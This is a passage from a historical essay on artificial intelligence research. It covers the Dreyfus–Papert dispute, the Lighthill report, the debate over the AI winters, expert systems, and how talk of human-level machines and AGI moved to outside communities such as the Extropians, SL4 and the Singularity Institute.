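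### Papert's rebuttal and a game of chess

Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously, but Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote the most thorough reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long memo marked as a draft, Papert (1968) called Dreyfus's discussion irresponsible and his facts "almost always wrong". Papert also wrote that Dreyfus understood programming so poorly that he called some programs impossible when a beginner could write them.

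Papert had real arguments against Dreyfus. When one method failed, he said, Dreyfus concluded that no method could work. Dreyfus also asked whether computers could play chess, when he should have asked how well a given computer could play. This seriously weakened his distinction between draughts, which he thought machines could manage, and chess, which he mostly thought they couldn't. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in draughts and 30 in chess. A program that looks six moves ahead must therefore consider about 118,000 sequences in draughts and 729 million in chess. The difference is enormous, but it is one of quantity, which a bigger computer can overcome. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

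Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus was holding machines to an unfair standard. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would have to leave out some facts, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person will sometimes do worse than another person for the same reason.

Dreyfus and Papert were partly talking past each other about stagnation. Dreyfus looked for finished machines and saw few. Papert pointed to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners each dealt with a narrow technical problem. He thought this change was a sign of maturity that an "amateur observer" would mistake for stagnation. His reply is fair but also convenient, because a field that really was stuck could say the same.

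Before he wrote the memo, Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which became known as Mac Hack. Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), reprinted the game in its newsletter under the phrase "no chess program can play even amateur chess", taken from Dreyfus's report. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had predicted nothing. He was right about that sentence, but he had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the method was near its limit, and a program that could beat him two years later weakened that evidence. The game did not test whether computers could understand ordinary language, the harder part of his case. Papert admitted he was scoring a debating point and said he found it irresistible.

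Gieryn found that scientists use labels such as "amateur" to expel a rival, and Papert titled a section of his memo "The Amateur Scientist Syndrome". Papert said he was not debating Dreyfus's conclusions, which his "maiden Aunt Agatha" held just as firmly. He objected to people praising Dreyfus's papers because they liked the conclusions. He also wrote that doubts about the honesty of AI researchers affected many discussions of the subject, so he was defending his colleagues' reputation as well as correcting mistakes. Like the Edinburgh anatomists, he had a professional interest in the dispute and some good evidence.

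Some people at MIT were hostile to Dreyfus himself as well as to his arguments. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but ate lunch with him openly because he thought his colleagues were treating Dreyfus badly. Weizenbaum told the historian Crevier that he had become the only member of the AI community whom anyone saw eating lunch with Dreyfus.

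### Shannon's doubts and Dreyfus's

Later readers have judged Dreyfus more favorably. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, because he doubted that a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would offer a useful critique. After reading Dreyfus's report, he judged its criticism of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it and had often misdescribed it when they did. He admits that he can't know whether the argument would have persuaded him without fifty years of hindsight.

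Later events also favour Dreyfus. The historian Thomas Haigh, who writes a column on the history of AI for the ACM's magazine, describes one example in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). In 1971, six years after Dreyfus's warning, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in plausible English. Researchers hoped that its techniques would lead to a general understanding of language, but, as with Dreyfus's tree-climber, the early progress did not lead to the goal. Winograd, who left AI research, later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration and that the program was never reliable even with its blocks.

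Dreyfus was wrong about the machines, though. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" he really meant a digital computer running the sort of program people wrote at the time. That reading makes much of the report defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and it beat Kasparov largely by counting out possible moves. *Alchemy and AI* (Wollowski, 2024), a set of teaching slides, describes the neural networks of that year as outperforming people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation. These networks run on ordinary digital hardware with vastly more capacity than the computers of 1965, as one would expect from Papert's objection.

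Some of Dreyfus's doubts were not new. He cited Shannon, who had already suggested that some tasks might need a different type of computer, and who probably had a higher reputation than Simon or Minsky. The comparison suggests that it mattered a good deal who was speaking. But the two men also differed in what they said. Shannon did not call anyone an alchemist, and he expected remarkable advances from rules of thumb within ten or twenty years.

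In the 1970s, AI researchers put more effort into representing knowledge and less into general methods of reasoning. Haigh says in lecture slides that they did so partly in response to Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and other critics. Dreyfus still remained an outsider, rather like Combe after physiologists had borrowed from phrenology.

Dreyfus predicted far too little progress for researchers' taste, and they treated him at least as harshly as they treated futurists. A dislike of optimism therefore does not explain why they disliked futurists. Optimists and pessimists could both threaten funding, because promising too much raises expectations that researchers will later disappoint, and calling the work alchemy gives sponsors a reason to stop paying at once. Dreyfus had told RAND to take stock "before we invest more time and money".

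### Translation, Edinburgh and the Pentagon

Some people who shared his doubts did influence funding. In 1966 a committee known as ALPAC reported on machine translation to its sponsors, the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had told McCarthy in 1961 that he was "not at all converted". The committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

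In 1973, Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, criticized AI research in a review for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much academic research. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. But he objected to the ambitious research, including the building of robots, that was supposed to join these two areas in a new science of machine intelligence.

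AI researchers answered Lighthill in print and in a televised debate at the Royal Institution, where Donald Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory argued against him. McCarthy mainly objected that Lighthill's scheme left no place for AI, which McCarthy understood as the study of problem solving in general, whether or not it resembled the workings of a brain or had a use in industry. The objection was serious because, if such a science exists, Lighthill had excluded it by definition without showing that it had failed.

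The replies could do little, because the council had probably already made up its mind. Haigh (2023) says in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. It is therefore risky to cite the report as a case of an argument changing officials' minds. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

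Haigh also draws on the historian Jon Agar to explain why the attack hurt. AI researchers had described narrow achievements, such as a program that solved puzzles, as steps towards general intelligence. This helped them make vast promises, but it also let a critic embarrass the whole field by questioning the connection. Lighthill and Dreyfus both did so, but Lighthill had the more useful credentials and, above all, a funding body that wanted to hear his criticism.

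In the United States the money came mostly from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, later DARPA. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford, and it gave grants to well-connected groups without competitive review or promises of particular results. Haigh writes that Congress ended this arrangement in 1973 by forbidding the agency to fund work without a direct military purpose. Members of Congress were worried, after Vietnam, that the military had too much power over university research, and were not reacting to Simon's forecasts. Histories that mention the American cuts in the same sentence as Lighthill's report can easily give the impression that Congress was punishing Simon for those forecasts.

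AI was still unusually vulnerable to losing its funding, because a few laboratories did most of the early work, needed expensive computers, and had produced little that a company would want to buy. Haigh concludes that the health of the field depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Researchers therefore had a financial reason to make bold forecasts as well as a reason to fear them.

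### McDermott on crackpottery

The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that AI had always been "on the border of crackpottery" because it had never been safely respectable. Many critics thought it had crossed that border.

McDermott worried about this border because of his colleagues' behaviour, not because of futurists. He complained that researchers would name part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believe it understood something. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether anybody was still impressed. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon that solved certain puzzles. Its name had caused a lot of needless excitement.

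Gieryn's anatomists defended science by keeping someone else out, whereas McDermott wanted insiders to police themselves so that outsiders would have less to attack. Someone who accepts his advice may well become impatient with a futurist who describes machines that don't exist yet in the most exciting words available. But McDermott's paper is evidence of a desire for self-policing, and only suggests impatience with futurists.

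### Expert systems and the 1984 warning

By 1980 researchers had a product to sell, the expert system. This is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, typically a few hundred, and applies them to new cases. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote the rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one such system to check customers' orders for computers, and credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year.

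Feigenbaum, whose definition of progress had annoyed Dreyfus, led the campaign for public money. Japan had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and he warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles. DARPA returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large programme that was supposed to produce self-driving military vehicles, among other things. Muehlhauser quotes an estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

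Hardly any of this concerned human-level machines. Muehlhauser looked for early-1980s claims about them and concluded that the excitement of the period was mostly about specialised products. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution, but most of the rest was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

Older researchers were alarmed. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune*, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He said researchers had locked themselves into ever greater exaggeration when money was hard to get, and he now feared that a fad would produce romantic hopes and then another great disappointment. In 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale complained that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had merely become affordable. Crevier also records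 that researchers who had lived through the 1960s warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

The warning became public at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces the panel discussion. It lists Schank as a panelist but not Minsky, although popular accounts often credit the warning to both. McDermott, who introduced the panel, spoke of "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. He described a worst case in which, within five years, the self-driving vehicles fail, the Japanese government gives up, every start-up collapses, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a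 nuclear war. He thought it unlikely, but he wanted researchers to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

His fellow panellist Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, said that educating the public would be difficult because most people made essentially no distinction between AI and computers in general and were worried about very capable machines. In the blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, Jang (2019) wrote that much of the transcript could have come from a discussion held 35 years later.

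Much of the worst case came true. DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical work, although its speech recognition research had gone well. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new specialist staff to maintain them. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the systems that ran them, which few other firms could afford. Senator notes in *Implications for AI Research* that such a bust affects research funding as well as commercial investment, so academics who had never sold anything also suffered. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

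### Working under other names

McDermott had also predicted that everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. In October 2005 the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff wrote that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". They gave their work plainer names, such as machine learning, informatics or analytics.

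People who worked on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, avoided calling their work AI partly from fear of ridicule and partly because the AI community had largely pushed them out. Haigh found that the main textbooks of the period dealt only with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Research on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition because AI had come to mean something else. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (2024) that until recently people would have classed neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data.

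Fear of losing funding wasn't the only reason to change the name. In the 1980s, when money was plentiful, promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial label than "artificial intelligence." So a researcher who wrote "machine learning" on a grant application in 1995 may have feared another AI winter, been describing the work accurately, or both.

### Was there a first AI winter?

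Histories of AI usually describe two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. Haigh agrees that the second happened but not the first. He looked for figures on the whole research community, not just the famous laboratories, and found two sets.

The first is membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence. It had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, supposedly the depth of the AI winter, it had 3,500. The growth of computing doesn't fully explain this increase, since ACM membership as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

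The other is Google's count of how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs in a large collection of English texts. It stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age, and rose steadily through the 1970s. It does show the later winter. The phrase became much more common in the 1980s and then declined, and by 2010 it appeared less than a third as often as at its peak.

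Neither figure measures funding. People could join SIGART without having a grant or even working on AI, and its bulletin described part of the community as a diffuse set of researchers in other fields. The phrase count includes books that attack AI. Haigh calls his analysis a first step, and he does not claim that nobody lost funding. But other accounts also describe growth in this period. The AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thought the promise of useful applications had kept overall funding up despite Lighthill and Congress. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, remembered "explosive growth" and said the problems only started to look harder a few years later.

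Individual groups did suffer. Michie's lost its support, and ARPA's funding for the Shakey robot project ended, after which Peter Hart, one of its researchers, moved into expert systems. Haigh thinks the legend arose because the cuts fell hardest on the few elite laboratories whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-generated summary of an interview with Haigh, adds that the early panels did not mention a previous winter and that MIT insiders applied the term "winter" to the 1970s in the 1990s.

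Some researchers already remembered an earlier disappointment, though they may not have had the word for it. In 1982, Winston recalled the days of scarce funding and a disappointment that had "happened before". This fits Haigh's account quite well, since Winston ran one of the elite laboratories. On the evidence available, Britain had a real collapse, a few American groups struggled, and the AI community as a whole kept growing.

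### How far fear explains the hostility

Researchers' caution about bold forecasts probably didn't begin with fear of another AI winter, though people often explain their hostility that way. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come fairly soon. That was eleven years before the 1984 panel and well before the expert-systems slump. If Haigh is right, most researchers in those years had not lived through a winter. Embarrassment would have been enough to make them cautious, because the founders' predicted dates had passed and the problems had turned out to be harder than anyone thought.

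Worry about funding also led researchers to exaggerate. By Winston's account, they did so because money was scarce, and Feigenbaum promised a great deal when he wanted more of it. Anyone who argues that this worry made researchers cautious has to explain why it so often made them boastful. Perhaps a promise benefits the person who makes it immediately, while the disappointment hurts the whole field later. The senior people at the 1984 panel could expect to still be around when the disappointment came.

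The explanation is much stronger for the years after 1987, when a broad slump followed a public warning. According to Markoff, some researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" at the field's low point because they feared looking like dreamers. A young researcher in 1995 who had heard about two winters also had just as much reason to be careful whether or not both had happened.

Even so, researchers mostly warned each other about their own work, such as products that didn't work, vehicles that didn't drive and programs with flattering names. McDermott's worst case includes no prediction of superhuman machines. It is plausible that these worries also led to hostility towards futurists, but these sources don't document it. If the public could not tell AI from computers in general, as Waldrop said, it was unlikely to tell a laboratory's promises from those of a writer on the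 singularity. A researcher with a grant to renew therefore had a reason to keep away from such a writer, even if she thought he might be right.

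## How talk of human-level machines moved outside the research field

Between the late 1980s and 2010, people who wanted to discuss human-level machines gained readers, mailing lists, donors and eventually their own conference, nearly all outside the AI community and without anyone planning it. Some of them began as respected insiders, but the field had already changed its focus before they drifted away. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, writes that most researchers turned from general-purpose systems to specialised ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had recognised how hard the original problem was.

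### Books for the general public

Harvard University Press published Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988. In its most famous passage, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top layer of the brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation. Once the patient can't tell them apart, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Moravec put this description of mind uploading in the same book as his estimates of when computers would match the brain.

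MIT Press published Ray Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. It included essays by Marvin Minsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the Association of American Publishers named it the outstanding computer science book of the year. It would have been hard to call Kurzweil an outsider then. He published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with a commercial publisher, and in them he wrote far more about what would happen to humanity after machines overtook it.

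Popular books like these aren't reviewed the way conference papers are, but they reach people who would never read a conference paper. Shane Legg, who later became a major AI researcher, was a software engineer in New Zealand when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a futurist's book. It led him to conclude that there was a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2028, as he told TIME in 2023, and he took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university and begin a doctorate in AI in 2003.

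### Mailing lists and an institute

In 1988 two philosophy students in California, who had renamed themselves Max More and Tom Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They added a mailing list in 1991. Its subscribers discussed superhuman machines alongside life extension, private digital money, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky posted there. Muehlhauser found this circle heavily represented among the collected forecasts of human-level AI.

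The list suited someone like Yudkowsky, who had no degree. He could put an idea to several hundred interested strangers and get objections the same day. A journal would have taken a year to respond and most likely would have rejected his work.

Around the turn of the century Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", from a scale he had devised for how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. Someone at level 1 is comfortable with virtual reality and with people living to a hundred. Human-equivalent AI and uploading come at level 3, and the singularity at level 4. Yudkowsky wanted subscribers who were no longer shocked by such ideas, so that they could skip the argument about whether any of this was absurd. This saved a lot of time, but it also made the list unsuitable for sceptical AI researchers who wanted to have that argument.

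The quality of discussion was apparently mixed. A writer for the software company APIContext, who followed SL4 and a similar list about AGI, remembers most of it as "little more than the hobbyist level". He makes exceptions for a few people trying to do more substantial work, including Ben Goertzel and "the odd academic like Marcus Hutter", who later supervised Legg's doctorate. This is one subscriber's memory, but he was sympathetic to the subject, so he had little reason to disparage the lists.

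In 2000 Yudkowsky, aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who shared his interests. The institute at first aimed to bring about advanced AI sooner. Yudkowsky came to fear that such a system could endanger humanity, and when the institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, it concentrated on that danger instead. In 2006 it began an annual Singularity Summit, initially at Stanford, with the investor Peter Thiel as a backer. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first summit a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

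A government research council would have sent Yudkowsky's plans to AI researchers for review, but the Atkinses could fund them without review. Private donors therefore made the work possible, but they also removed one of the few occasions when the AI community would have had to read it. The funding wasn't especially lavish, and as late as 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

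Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 as part of the philosophy faculty, so even the most prestigious of the new institutions had no formal connection with AI research.

### From "Real AI" to AGI

Goertzel had more technical ambitions. In the late 1990s he founded Webmind, a start-up that tried to train a sort of digital baby on the early internet, but it went bust. He then began collecting chapters for a book on building general intelligence. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, a feature for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) places him in a "fringe community of researchers" who had dreamed of humanlike machines for years.

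Goertzel's provisional title for the book was *Real AI*, but in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he recalls, "I knew that was too controversial." It would have implied that everyone else in the field was working on fake AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better. He later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997. The book is usually dated 2007, although Goertzel gives 2005 and Wang 2006.

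Legg later told Heaven that he didn't have a very clear definition in mind and hadn't thought he needed one, because he meant a field of study, not a particular kind of machine. Goertzel's contributors used the word "general" mostly to signal what they opposed. Wang writes that many of them regarded AGI as the original AI, with a letter added because people working on specific problems had taken over the old name. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* also traces the term's popularity to computer scientists frustrated with the direction of their field.

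Two groups abandoned the bare term "artificial intelligence" within about fifteen years, for opposite reasons. In the 1990s, some researchers called their work machine learning or informatics because "AI" made them sound like dreamers. By the 2000s, people who hoped to build human-level machines thought "AI" sounded too modest, like a term for software that recommends films.

About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. Wang and Goertzel answered eight common objections in the introduction to its proceedings. Critics had told them, for instance, that general intelligence doesn't exist, that existing AI research already covered it, that it was too early to start, and that AGI was just hype. Most of these are objections to the project itself, and only the complaint about hype is about how its supporters behaved.

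The annual AGI conference began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Wang writes that mainstream AI did not widely accept the AGI researchers' view that intelligence should be studied as a whole, "so these researchers organized their own conferences". He does not claim that existing conferences had banned them.

### How separation fed on itself

Ordinary conferences were a poor fit for predictions of human-level machines, so nobody needed to ban futurists from them. Reviewers for a machine learning conference look for something they can check, typically a proof or a better score on a standard test. A forecast, or a design for a complete mind that nobody has built, offers neither. Askell, Grosse and their co-organisers described much the same difficulty when they ran a workshop on human-level AI in 2023. Many colleagues had talked to them about the subject in private, but it was "not a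 topic that one can easily write papers about", and no single field "owns" the discussion. The difficulty must have been greater in 2003, before language models made the subject fashionable.

People therefore wrote and talked about human-level machines in popular books, on mailing lists and at meetings they ran themselves. Those places were less selective, so good work appeared next to hobbyists' speculation and advice about cryonics. An AI researcher who saw this might reasonably conclude that the subject attracted cranks and stay away, and without researchers like her the standard was unlikely to improve. When somebody next raised the subject at a mainstream conference, researchers had a further reason to doubt it because it was absent from respectable publications.

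The evidence is stronger for the first half of this loop than for the second. Wang documents that people left because the field had no place for them. The claim that leaving then counted against them rests on a few recollections and on the inference that a sensible person would probably have judged them by the company they kept. The work done outside the field may also have been weak to begin with, in which case reviewers would have been right to reject it.

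Goertzel thinks the separate conference helped as well. The organisers often scheduled it alongside one of the big mainstream conferences so people could attend both. He told MIT Technology Review that a book alone might have come and gone, but the conference took place every year "with more and more students coming". A group that can't get into the main venues may do better to start its own than to wait, even if doing so makes it look like a sect for a while.

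### "The lunatic fringe"

Legg has given the best-known account of how an interest in AGI affected a researcher's reputation. Heaven interviewed him in 2020 for *Artificial general intelligence: Are we close, and does it even make sense to try?* and quoted him again five years later. "Talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the lunatic fringe," Legg said. When he and Demis Hassabis founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, they still got "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences".

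He told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading machine-learning researchers, had thought him "pretty crazy" for predicting AGI in 2028.

Others agree with him. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, told Heaven that AGI used to be a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said he had thought it was loony. Heaven paraphrases both men, so "dirty word" and "loony" may not be exactly what they said.

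Even Hassabis seems to have been nervous when he spoke to a friendly audience at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to a magazine profile republished by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, he began to say that he would discuss approaches to building something, then stalled before saying "AGI". The writer thought Hassabis hesitated at hearing himself state his ambition out loud, but he may just have lost his place.

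These recollections come from people who later became very successful, so they need some discounting. Someone who was mocked and then proved right has good reason to remember the mockery as worse than it was, because that makes a better story. Presenters on Google DeepMind's own podcast now introduce Legg with the phrase "lunatic fringe" as if it were an honour. People who talked about AGI in 2002, got the same eye-rolling and gave up don't get interviewed, and neither do those who were wrong.

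Ng's testimony is the most useful of the three because he is admitting to his own attitude rather than complaining about other people's. But none of them says exactly what the scoffers objected to. According to Legg, Hinton and Bengio thought his *date* was crazy, which is a judgement about a forecast. Eye-rolling at the mere mention of AGI is harder to read as a judgement about anything specific.

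### Immortality, robots and Bill Joy

By 2000, AI researchers who took human-level machines seriously were working on a subject that also attracted people who hoped to live for ever, most conspicuously Kurzweil. He told *Rolling Stone* that a person is a "mind file" with no backup, so that "when our hardware dies, our software dies with it". His father died of a heart attack at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts how Kurzweil, in mourning, began to think about bringing the dead back to life as an engineering problem. He has said that he expects to have his father back.

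Vinge's science fiction was another awkward association. A researcher who publicly defended the possibility of a machine matching a human mind could expect to hear about other people's novels and grief, though neither affects whether such a machine is possible.

It clearly mattered to Bill Joy who told him about sentient robots. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a major computer company, had never worked in AI. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, although the ideas had been in print since at least 1988. Then he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and heard a strong case from someone he respected. In April 2000, his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could each produce things that copy themselves out of control, and proposed that scientists give up some lines of research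 altogether.

Joy also described being persuaded by a gloomy passage in Kurzweil's book about people drifting into dependence on machines, then turning the page and discovering that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski had killed three people with bombs and maimed a computer scientist who was a friend of Joy's. Joy thought the argument deserved an answer regardless of who had made it, but it is easy to see why few computer scientists wanted to be seen giving one.

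The essay caused a stir, and Joy was prominent enough that people answered him. John Seely Brown, the former director of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid replied in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They argued that Joy had treated technology as if it developed by itself. Governments, courts, markets and protesters all shape what people do with an invention, as had just happened with genetically modified food. This is a fairly good argument against inevitability, although it does little to show that the machines can't be built. Their title also grouped Joy, the chief scientist of Sun, with the futurists.

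### Hofstadter and the charge of religion

Hofstadter tried to get the futurists a proper hearing. On 1 April 2000 he held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" In his announcement he wrote that Kurzweil's and Moravec's new books were "not the works of crackpots", though he found their scenarios shocking and like science fiction. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy all took part. The other panellists included Ralph Merkle, who worked on nanotechnology, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who were known for programs that improve by a process like natural selection. The panellists were distinguished, but none of them worked in the statistical machine learning that was taking over AI.

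By 2007 Hofstadter had lost patience. In an interview with *American Scientist* he called Kurzweil's and Moravec's books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". He compared them to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody can separate the two any more. He added that this was hard to deal with precisely because the writers were smart. He also thought Kurzweil was terrified of dying. (He has since changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people.)

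Hofstadter's complaint is about the work itself, since he had read it and given its authors a platform. His complaint also explains how someone could reject the good ideas without ever judging them. Separating them from the rubbish takes days, and a researcher with no particular interest in uploading would have to be quite generous to spend that much time on it.

The remark about death belongs to a more general accusation, that the singularity is a religion whose believers expect a transformation after which they will escape death. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds", from a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod, became a standard joke about it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one where people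 have new bodies.

Kurzweil answered the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. The writer George Gilder had described his views as a substitute for people who had lost their traditional faith. Kurzweil conceded at least apparent similarities, but wrote that being a "Singularitarian" was a matter of understanding, not faith. He said he had not been looking for a faith and had begun studying technology trends because an inventor needs to know what components will be available by the time a product is ready.

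This doesn't fit easily with his other statement that his father's death first got him interested in future technology, though perhaps both are true. In any case, neither grief nor a commercial motive is much evidence of whether his graphs are correct. Armstrong and Sotala's data also gave little support to the idea that forecasters pick dates just in time to save their own lives.

The charge that belief in AGI resembles a religion has some force when it concerns how people treat evidence. Heaven points out that believers in AGI tend to move their dates when a deadline passes and go on believing. If they would keep a forecast however often it failed, the comparison is fair. But the criticism applies only to people who do this, not to the hypothesis itself.

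The association has persisted beyond that period. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) connects definitions of AGI with adherents of "fringe ideologies" and with the commercial interests of the companies building it. In *Book Review*, Aaronson complained that outsiders seldom look past the oddities of the community around Yudkowsky. He wrote that a book by the journalist Tom Chivers was nearly the only outside account to judge the group's ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive".

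### Insiders who wanted the old goal back

Many established researchers discussed human-level AI, so the subject was not simply taboo. Nils Nilsson, a former president of the main American AI society, argued in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that the field had shifted from general problem solvers to specialised programs and should resume work on general, humanlike competence. Ten years later, he published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, whose title suggests he expected scepticism. He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do, and wanted researchers to build systems that could be taught any job, as a person can. Both articles appeared in *AI Magazine*, which the society publishes.

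Minsky was less polite. In 2003 he told an audience at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s", and he complained that graduate students were wasting years soldering little robots. He had also gone at least as far as the futurists in his own predictions. In his 1994 *Scientific American* article, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, he answered yes, "but they will be our children", and looked forward to replacing worn-out brains with artificial parts. No one seems to have treated him as an outsider for it; his reputation was secure by then, as Simon's had been.

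Younger researchers could raise the subject as well. In December 2005 Ng, then at Stanford, co-organised a workshop called "Towards Human-Level AI" at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The invited speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Yann LeCun, whose slides have the same title as the workshop. The organisers asked whether existing techniques could be combined to reach human level and, if not, where they fell short. They offered "dog-level" or even "mouse-level" AI as less ambitious goals. The blogger yaroslavvb (2005) wrote in *Trends in Machine Learning according to Google Scholar* that one message of the day was that perhaps researchers should try for rat-level AI first. The blogger suggested starting with a pigeon, because pigeons' ability to tell painting styles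 apart had already been measured.

Bengio (2007) listed "Building AI" among the "grand goals" in his slides for a summer school on neural networks, and asked whether the machine learning community had "turn[ed] its back on it". By Legg's account, Bengio also thought a prediction of human-level AI by 2028 was pretty crazy. He was happy to work towards the goal but saw no reason to think it was close.

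Ng's position is harder to work out, since he ran a workshop on human-level AI and also thought AGI was loony. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been using "AGI" to mean the company pitches and near-term promises associated with the name. A letter he wrote to readers about 17 years after the workshop, *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, supports the second reading. He called AGI one of the grandest challenges of the age, and said that hype had made "many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it". He compared AGI to cold fusion, where failed promises of cheap energy meant that for a time even responsible scientists risked their reputations by discussing it. But he blamed entrepreneurs and business titans for the hype and dated the worst of it to around a decade before he was writing, so on his account much of the damage came after 2010 and had little to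 do with the Extropians.

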